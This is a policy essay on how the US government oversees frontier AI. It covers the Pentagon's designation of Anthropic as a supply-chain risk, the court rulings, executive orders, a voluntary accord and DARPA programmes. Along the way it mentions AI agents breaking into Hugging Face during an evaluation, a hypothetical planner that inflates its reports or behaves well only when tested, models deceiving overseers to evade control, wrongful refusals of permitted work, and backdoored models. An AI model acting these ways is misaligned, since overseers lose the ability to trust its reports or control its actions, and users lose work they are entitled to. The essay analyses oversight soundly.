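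The 30-day rule is easier to meet than it sounds for some kinds of test, because testers can put thousands of prompts to a language model in an afternoon. But they can't hurry an exercise in which staff officers use the model for a week, and they would have to repeat it for each new version.

Hegseth didn't define alignment. He ordered measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but the public text includes none for alignment, so officials following it would have trouble telling whether the risk he accepted was growing. His comparison is reasonable for software that drafts routine reports, where staff can correct a mistake the same day. The strategy also covers AI agents that help with work from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Mistakes in that work may be impossible to correct, but the memorandum applies the same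 judgement to it as to routine reports.

### Two limits and a deadline

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), by Judge Rita Lin, traces the dispute mostly from uncontested facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 CDAO gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

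In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for each. The company argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake might cause. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the dispute was over who had the right to decide, and no planned operation depended on the outcome.

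Delay was part of the argument too. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer who has a launcher in view for 20 minutes would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operational decisions.

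On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on the 27th. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use emergency production law to compel it to provide Claude. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

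### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the department on 25 September.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain law |
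| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Punishment for speech? | Yes | No; Anthropic had refused a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Harmful | Harmless |
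| Result | Designation struck down | Designation stands |

Michael had justified the designations in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle. Lin found nothing in the record to explain how it could do so. Once Anthropic has supplied a finished model to the department or a contractor, the company can't access the model, alter it or see what anyone asks it. The department and the companies that host Claude test each new version before approving it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect.

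The remaining issue was trust in the company, and Lin thought the government's own conduct undermined its claim to distrust Anthropic. Days before the designations, Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. She also held that § 3252 didn't cover the company's conduct, but accepted that the department was free to buy AI from someone else.

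Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, didn't dispute Lin's reading of § 3252 but held that the 2018 law was broader. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training as manipulation because it stopped Claude from doing certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas thought manipulation was a "certainty", given the restrictions.

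The majority also needed evidence that the risk was serious. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on two episodes, Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would break its terms of use. Lin's account makes both look weaker. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. She also describes a remark about the operation by an unnamed executive to another supplier, after which Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the department's fear was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because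 national security was at stake.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law also required malice and didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The rulings are compatible as readings of two different laws, but they are harder to reconcile on why the department acted. Lin found that it retaliated for Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found no connection with the company's advocacy, though Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describes the facts and record as the same. If Lin is right, the designations are poor evidence of what the Pentagon means by reliability, because officials would have used any label that hurt the company. The January strategy is better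 evidence, since it predates the designations and applies to every supplier.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued in its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as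 ongoing in mid-November. Meanwhile, the department may still bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin's permanent injunction against the other designation remains in force, according to National Law Review.

### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI also restricts military use of its models. In a statement of 8 July 2026, the company said its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the statement. The first two limits closely resemble Anthropic's, and the third appears to go further.

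The Pentagon didn't designate OpenAI a supply-chain risk, which counts against the view that limits of this kind make a supplier unreliable. The contract wording may explain the difference. A ban on "mass domestic surveillance" barely restricts the department if it only covers surveillance that is already illegal, and it is unclear from OpenAI's summary whether its limits go beyond existing law. In a February note to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival hours after losing the Pentagon's business.

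The companies also talked differently about who has authority over military decisions. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they don't get to weigh in on whether particular military operations are good or bad, according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt. The July statement said companies should help inform decisions about the military's use of AI, "not make them alone". Anthropic had also publicly accepted that the department makes military decisions, but it refused to give up its two limits.

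### Whether a restriction is a kind of unreliability

The argument for treating a supplier's built-in restriction as unreliability needs four premises:

1. Commanders must know whether a tool will work when they need it. Neither side disputes this. Anthropic used it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons.
2. A supplier's restrictions make the tool harder to predict. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, which backs the government. He says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The obvious reply is that planners can work around a limit they know about. If Claude always refused to choose targets, they would give that job to something else.
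3. The supplier's motive makes no difference. This is true for a soldier whose tool has just refused an order. It's less true for an official predicting what a supplier will do next, because a saboteur hides changes and an honest company can be asked about them.
4. Nothing milder would deal with the risk. At the May hearing Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. But Claude can also reach the department inside other contractors' products, so declining to buy it directly wouldn't remove it.

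The government's best evidence for the second premise would be refusals of requests that the supplier's rules permit. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, 10 of which break those rules. It refuses all 10 and wrongly refuses 0.5 per cent of the rest, or about 50. Five out of six refusals then block work the supplier meant to allow. The CDC's trouble with the commercial model looks like an example. Planners can't work around such refusals in advance because they can't predict them from the published rules.

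Testers can measure refusals. A contract could list the tasks the department needs and set a maximum refusal rate for each, just as it sets a minimum rate for finding launchers. If the product exceeded that limit, it would be faulty, whatever the supplier's motives. Lin noted that nothing in the record showed which milder measures the department had considered, whereas the D.C. Circuit accepted that none was available. Both courts would have learned more from data on how often Claude Gov, the version built for national security users, refused ordinary military tasks than from the department's fears or the company's assurances.

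It also matters whether a restriction is written into a contract or trained into the model. Lin found that the usage policy for the department was purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Claude Gov's monitoring software could record risk scores but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Of the company's protections, then, only training could stop a task partway through. A contractual ban on autonomous weapons might lead to a lawsuit, but it can't make a model stop responding during a battle. The D.C. Circuit's argument is therefore stronger for refusals that come from training than for the two limits that started the dispute.

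### Who decides, and whether the model complies

The usual definition of alignment refers to the goals of a system's designers or users, which works when both want the same thing. Here Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted different things, so a model that followed Anthropic's intentions perfectly would have disappointed the Pentagon. Their disagreement over whose intentions should govern is about authority. Whichever side prevails, there is still a separate question about alignment, which is whether the model follows those intentions.

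| | The model does what the decider intends | The model does something else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The army decides | The planner searches any area it may lawfully search | The planner accepts every order but inflates its reports |
| The supplier decides | The model refuses the forbidden tasks and does the rest well | The model refuses permitted tasks, or does forbidden ones when someone rephrases the request |

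An "any lawful use" clause moves a contract from the bottom row to the top, but it doesn't move a model out of the right-hand column. The planner that accepts every order might look ideal to a buyer who counts refusals, but headquarters would go on sending patrols after lorries.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law blurs the two questions. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Developers arrange how a model functions whenever they train it, including when they train it not to inflate its reports or resist being switched off. On that reading, "manipulate" would cover much alignment work as well as sabotage, and a supplier's position would depend on whether the department wanted the result. But the Secretary must also find that excluding a product is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure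 would be enough, so a broad definition doesn't put every developer at risk of exclusion.

Amodei's two objections also differ in whether testing could address them. The department's testers could investigate whether Claude is reliable enough to control weapons by running realistic trials against a simulated enemy. If Claude passed, Anthropic would need another reason for that limit. No trial could answer the objection to mass surveillance, because the company was worried about a model that would do the job flawlessly.

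## National security law as the basis for US oversight of frontier models

The Pentagon can decide which models it buys, but being a customer gives it no say over the rest of a developer's work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, which involved no military contract. Officials who want to know what a frontier model can do before such an incident need either the developer's consent or a law that requires the developer to cooperate.

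American officials concentrate on cyber and biological dangers, and one explanation is that the law leaves them little choice. The argument runs as follows:

1. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models.
2. Presidents who want to oversee the models therefore use powers that Congress gave them for national security.
3. Those powers require a link to national defence.
4. So officials measure capabilities with an obvious link to defence, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and leave out misaligned goals.

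The agencies' missions would lead to much the same pattern as the law would. If the law is the cause, a new statute would widen what officials look at, but if the missions are, officials might go on measuring the same things under any statute.

### What Congress has and hasn't passed

Congress has not passed a general law on AI, if "general" means a law that puts duties on developers. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which heads CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, mainly coordinates federal research.

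The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, could fill the gap. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, a subject much closer to alignment research than to weapons.

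A bill like that would be hard to pass even after the November elections. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 there plus 290 in the House to override a veto. Democrats would therefore need four Republican senators to pass the bill, but 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by President Trump. Wiblin thinks that narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reporting to Congress, might attract that many.

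Without a general statute, presidents still have options other than security powers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, whatever the product. Agencies can attach conditions to what they buy. A president can also ask companies to do something voluntarily, which needs no statute.

### A Korean War law and the 2023 order

President Biden used a security power, the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act is best known for letting the government put its orders ahead of a factory's other orders, but section 705 also lets the president gather information. Officials can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, either to carry out the act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The section doesn't let officials order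 a company to retrain a model or delay its release.

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, applied this power to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". They had to report:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

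The order set interim thresholds based on the amount of computation. For most models the line was 10²⁶ operations in training, and for models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10²³. Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model as about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with a trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need

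6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

which falls just under the line. Two trillion more tokens would take it over.

Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size would take about 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed.

Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. Computation is easy to count before anyone has tested a model, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Developers can make a model more capable without using more computation in training, either by using better data or by letting the model compute for longer when it answers.

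The Commerce Department surveyed developers in early 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September. Companies would have to report each quarter whether they had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. Officials expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

The department never finished the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. Biden's order had made companies report the results of red-team tests but hadn't set a test they had to pass, so BNO News' *Trump signs order creating national “Genesis Mission” for AI research* (2025) slightly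 overstates the change when it says Trump removed federal testing requirements for companies. Epoch estimates that the first publicly released model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was probably xAI's Grok 3, which came out the month after the revocation.

Critics of the 2023 order argued that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to help the government obtain tanks and steel, and that Biden was using it to supervise software. No court ruled on this before the order was revoked. The act's definition of national defence supports Biden's use of it, since it includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. That definition easily covers a model that could help someone attack a power station. The act's powers require a link to defence, but the link can be quite loose.

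### Evasion of human control in a security order

Executive Order 14110 is also the best evidence that security powers can cover AI with misaligned goals. It defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its ability, or potential ability, to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

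So the order's drafters thought a model that deceives its overseers could be a security matter in its own right. They also applied this view to reporting by requiring companies, until NIST wrote its guidance on red-teaming, to include the results of any tests of whether a model could copy or spread itself.

In practice, computation thresholds determined who had to report under Executive Order 14110, so the developer of a deceptive model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would have been exempt. The order lasted less than 15 months, and nobody tested in court whether the Defense Production Act allowed the government to ask about deception unconnected to weapons or infrastructure.

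The law gave officials much more power to ask about a large model than to act on what they learned. If a developer's red team had found that a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, the company would have had to tell the Commerce Department, which could then have asked for more detail. But the department couldn't have used section 705 to stop the release.

Biden's national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, of 24 October 2024, covered a similar mixture of subjects. It assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA and nuclear and radiological testing to the Energy Department. The civilian institute at NIST, since renamed, was to test at least two frontier models before release, with their developers' consent. The subjects of these tests included cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, whether models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, and whether they could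 automate the development of other models with such abilities.

Trump replaced this memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the earlier memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on. This rule addresses the fear that suppliers will interfere with a model, which also led the Pentagon to use its supply-chain powers against Anthropic.

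The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum mentions constitutional rights but gives agencies little help in protecting them. The earlier memorandum emphasised human rights, civil liberties and privacy. Both presidents directed the same agencies with much the same legal authority, so the change in emphasis was a policy choice.

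### Executive Order 14409 step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 three days before he replaced the memorandum. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* connects the order with concern that models like Anthropic's Mythos could find long-overlooked flaws in crucial software. Anthropic had announced in April that it would give Mythos to selected partners first, so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want to slow innovation, but the legal publication Lawfare found the final text nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May.

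The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. Benchmark. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, lead the design of a classified way to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They had 60 days, until 1 August.
2. Threshold. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
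3. Assessment. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the definition.
4. Access. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. Partners. The developer and the government together choose who gets the model early. The purpose is to protect critical infrastructure.

The order also provides that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

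The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to selected organizations, although press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. The government could have access from 30 January, two months before the public. If its testers found something alarming in February, they could warn the company and try to persuade it to wait, but the order gives them no power to require a delay.

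The text names no statute as its authority. Its opening words refer only to the Constitution and "the laws of the United States", and a voluntary arrangement hardly needs more. This seriously weakens the argument that law narrows the agenda, because Trump could have invited developers to submit their models for tests of deception or resistance to shutdown on the same legal basis. The definition of a covered frontier model also omits biological weapons, although they would meet any test of relevance to defence. The alarm over Mythos explains the choice of cyber better than the law does.

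A cyber threshold could still cover some of the models that alignment researchers worry about. An agent needs hacking skill to break out of a test environment, so the models behind the Hugging Face attack would probably score highly on a cyber benchmark. But such a benchmark measures whether a model can break into a computer when asked, so two models with the same score could differ in whether they would do it unasked.

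### Secret tests and the NSA's two jobs

The administration finished its framework on time and then kept it confidential. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that no one has to publish results or say who took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked the White House to release the framework. Outsiders know that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman disclosed it, and he called the process "productive".

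In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticizes the order, which Liu reads as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The text clearly lets the director set the threshold. It's less clear about who decides on individual models, because it says only that developers can "engage the Federal Government" to find out. Outsiders can't tell whether another agency makes those decisions.

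Tests are likely to misclassify some models near any threshold. Suppose a model is covered if it completes at least 30 of 50 hacking tasks, or 60 per cent. A model whose true success rate is 55 per cent would reach 30 by luck more than a quarter of the time, while one whose true rate is 65 per cent would fall short nearly one time in five. More tasks or repeated runs would reduce these errors, but developers and the public can't see how many tasks or runs the agencies use.

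The NSA also has conflicting uses for software flaws, because it both protects government networks and breaks into foreign ones. In 2017 other governments' hackers used a leaked NSA tool in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which disrupted British hospitals and global shipping. Another part of Executive Order 14409 requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse that finds flaws with AI companies' help and decides which to fix first. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* objects that the NSA and its partners would control whether and when flaws got fixed, and by whom.

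There are good reasons to classify some of this. A realistic test may contain real flaws that nobody has fixed. Published tasks could also end up in models' training data, and the scores would then mean little. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, and the government would want to keep any such advantage private. But the column also acknowledges that nobody would accept secret tests for drugs or cars.

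These reasons apply to the tasks and perhaps to individual scores, but they don't explain why the government can't publish its error rates, the names of willing participants or the criteria for trusted partners. Liu proposes that NIST publish those criteria. She also wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their staff already hold clearances, so the tasks could stay secret.

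Her proposal would make the assessors independent of AI companies, because the centres' agreements restrict outside work. It would do less to make them independent of the government. One of the centres she suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, works mainly for the NSA.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, named after his preferred term for the technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering branch, and the government's personnel office. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* interprets Clayton's appointment as giving the effort a strong national security dimension. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence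 Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), Clayton believes "the risk of not being first is high".

The reported charter is broader than its chairman's job would suggest. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it covers AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. The force is also supposed to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards.

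*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted the charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to deliver its findings. They are therefore due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the members agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Its three subjects are "model control and accountability", cybersecurity and biosecurity. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

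Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who justified Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, is building the system through which AI companies will report incidents. The force's leaders have warned the companies that they won't tolerate "delayed notification". The companies have no legal duty to use the system, so this warning and Michael's role in the designation may make Anthropic less willing to volunteer bad news. By contrast, a draft provision for the Defense Department would protect people who report AI incidents in good faith and would emphasise learning over punishment, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*.

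Trahan told CNN that the force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. She has a point about reporting in particular, because Clayton's group can recommend a legal duty to report but can't create one.

### What six companies promised

Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although Trump has called it "morally binding".

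The accord's subject is close to alignment. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies will work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. They will also try to make sure that their systems don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The federal government therefore got a promise about what AI systems do uninstructed without relying on a statute or citing an enemy.

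The administration met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on these dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas".
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards in place. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

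The White House's description of the controls mentions only models that access systems in unexpected ways, so an auditor could pass a model that never hacked anything but misreported its own work, as the drone's planner did. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors who want to be rehired a reason to be lenient. If a company publicly claimed to meet the accord and didn't, the Federal Trade Commission might still be able to act by treating the claim as deceptive.

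### The Senate bill on defence contractors

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to use the Pentagon's buying power to impose duties that companies couldn't ignore. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, sets out the terms of their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations that made those companies:

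- describe their security measures and who has access to model weights and training
- disclose cases in which models evaded safeguards or took "unprompted autonomous actions"
- certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that they were material.

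The proposal appears to have grown out of a concern about spies. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks promoted an earlier version for the annual defence bill and pointed to Chinese nationals who work at American AI companies. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a related amendment from June, offered companies only voluntary guidance on espionage and other risks from their staff. The October bill brings the insider comparison into legislation by treating the model, as well as the staff, as a possible source of danger. This counts against the view that oversight tied to defence cannot cover misaligned goals. Congress can easily connect those goals to defence when the Pentagon depends on the model.

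The link limits whom the bill would cover. A developer that sold nothing to the Pentagon would not have to report to it, however dangerous its models were. Anthropic might not have to report because the Pentagon left it out of its May 2026 agreements on classified networks.

The senators' bill was still a proposal in October, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. The annual defence bill is an obvious way to pass it, but by mid-November that bill's progress had become tied to negotiations over defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

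### What states can require without a defence link

American states have a general power to protect health and safety, so their AI laws don't need a connection to defence. California used this power in September 2025 to pass SB 53, which also covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades human control. They must also normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York passed a similar law that year.

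| Measure | Legal basis | Can officials enforce it? | Behaviour nobody instructed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Defense Production Act, for reporting | Yes, but only to get information | Part of the definition of a dual-use model |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | No statute named | No | Not part of the threshold |
| White House accord (2026) | None; a promise | Not directly | Central |
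| Senate bill (proposed) | Pentagon contracts | Yes, against large contractors | Companies must report it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | State power over health and safety | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million | Some cases count as incidents |

The legal basis predicts the third column much better than the fourth. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, but Congress can, so it matters that Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws.

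Congress can regulate interstate commerce, so its members don't need to justify AI bills on national security grounds, but some do anyway. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four bills that Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee introduced in November. One would help civilian agencies see which AI agents run on their networks, restrict what those agents can access and switch them off. These controls would work against a misaligned agent as well as a hijacked one, but the sponsor, Matt Van Epps, justified them by calling every agent "a new potential target for adversaries". His committee's responsibility for homeland security explains that wording better than any limit on what Congress may regulate.

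## Whether the framing explains which research gets funded

A committee's job can shape how its members justify a bill, and an agency's job may also shape which research it funds. The claim is that an agency is more likely to fund a topic that addresses a failure its mission makes it responsible for, other things being equal, such as cost, whether anyone can do the work, and whether anyone could tell if it had succeeded.

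If the framing explains which research gets funded, then changing the mission should change the funding. If the army gave its reconnaissance drone to a forest service that looks for fires, the forest service would still fund research on fog but would have no reason to fund research on painted patches. Neither owner would fund research on a planner that behaves well only during testing until such a planner seemed to threaten its work.

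### How DARPA chooses a programme

DARPA hires programme managers for a few years at a time and expects them to bring ideas. Jackel, in *Program Management at DARPA*, recalls arriving with only a general charter to apply machine learning to robotics. A manager then has to persuade the agency's leaders to pay. According to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*, every programme begins with answers to eight questions. George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977, wrote them. In short:

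1. What are you trying to do, without jargon?
2. How do people do it now, and what holds them back?
3. What is new about your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What mid-term and final exams will show whether it is working?

Suppose one team wants to make the drone's recogniser work in fog. It can answer the fourth question by saying that brigades lose launchers in bad weather, and its exam is accuracy on foggy photographs. Another team wants to detect planners that behave well only in trials. No brigade has complained about such a planner, and an exam is hard to design because nobody has a collection of planners known to have the problem. The team could plant the behaviour in some planners and test whether its method detects it, but then it would have to argue that planted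 behaviour resembles behaviour that arises on its own.

If DARPA turned down the second team, the reason might have been its answer to the fourth question or the eighth. Outsiders see only the funded programmes, so they can't tell which question led DARPA to reject the other proposals.

DARPA also asks who will use the results, though it does not always require a military user. In its solicitations for the 2024 programmes ASIMOV and AI Quantified, relevance to DARPA's mission is the second of three criteria, after scientific merit and before cost. Proposers must show that they can pass the technology to "the research, industrial, and/or operational military communities", so other researchers could be the users. In the Moment, a 2022 programme, was stricter about its optional third phase, which DARPA would fund only if a government partner was seriously interested.

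### What the solicitations name as the failure

The table lists the failure that DARPA or IARPA cited as the reason for each programme. AI Forge is a set of research challenges that will lead to a solicitation.

| Programme | Failure named | Who causes it | How success is measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainable AI (2017) | Users can't understand or manage the system | Nobody | Users' understanding, trust and performance |
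| GARD (2019) | Manipulated inputs or data deceive the model | Enemy | Accuracy regained under attack |
| TrojAI (begun 2020) | A supplied model hides a trigger | Enemy | Correct detection of models with Trojans |
| In the Moment (2022) | No right answer exists, so there is no usual basis for trusting an algorithm to decide | Nobody | How often experts prefer to delegate to it |
| ASIMOV (2024) | Nobody can measure whether an autonomous weapon is ready to act ethically | Nobody | Share of scenarios scored, and consistency of the scores |
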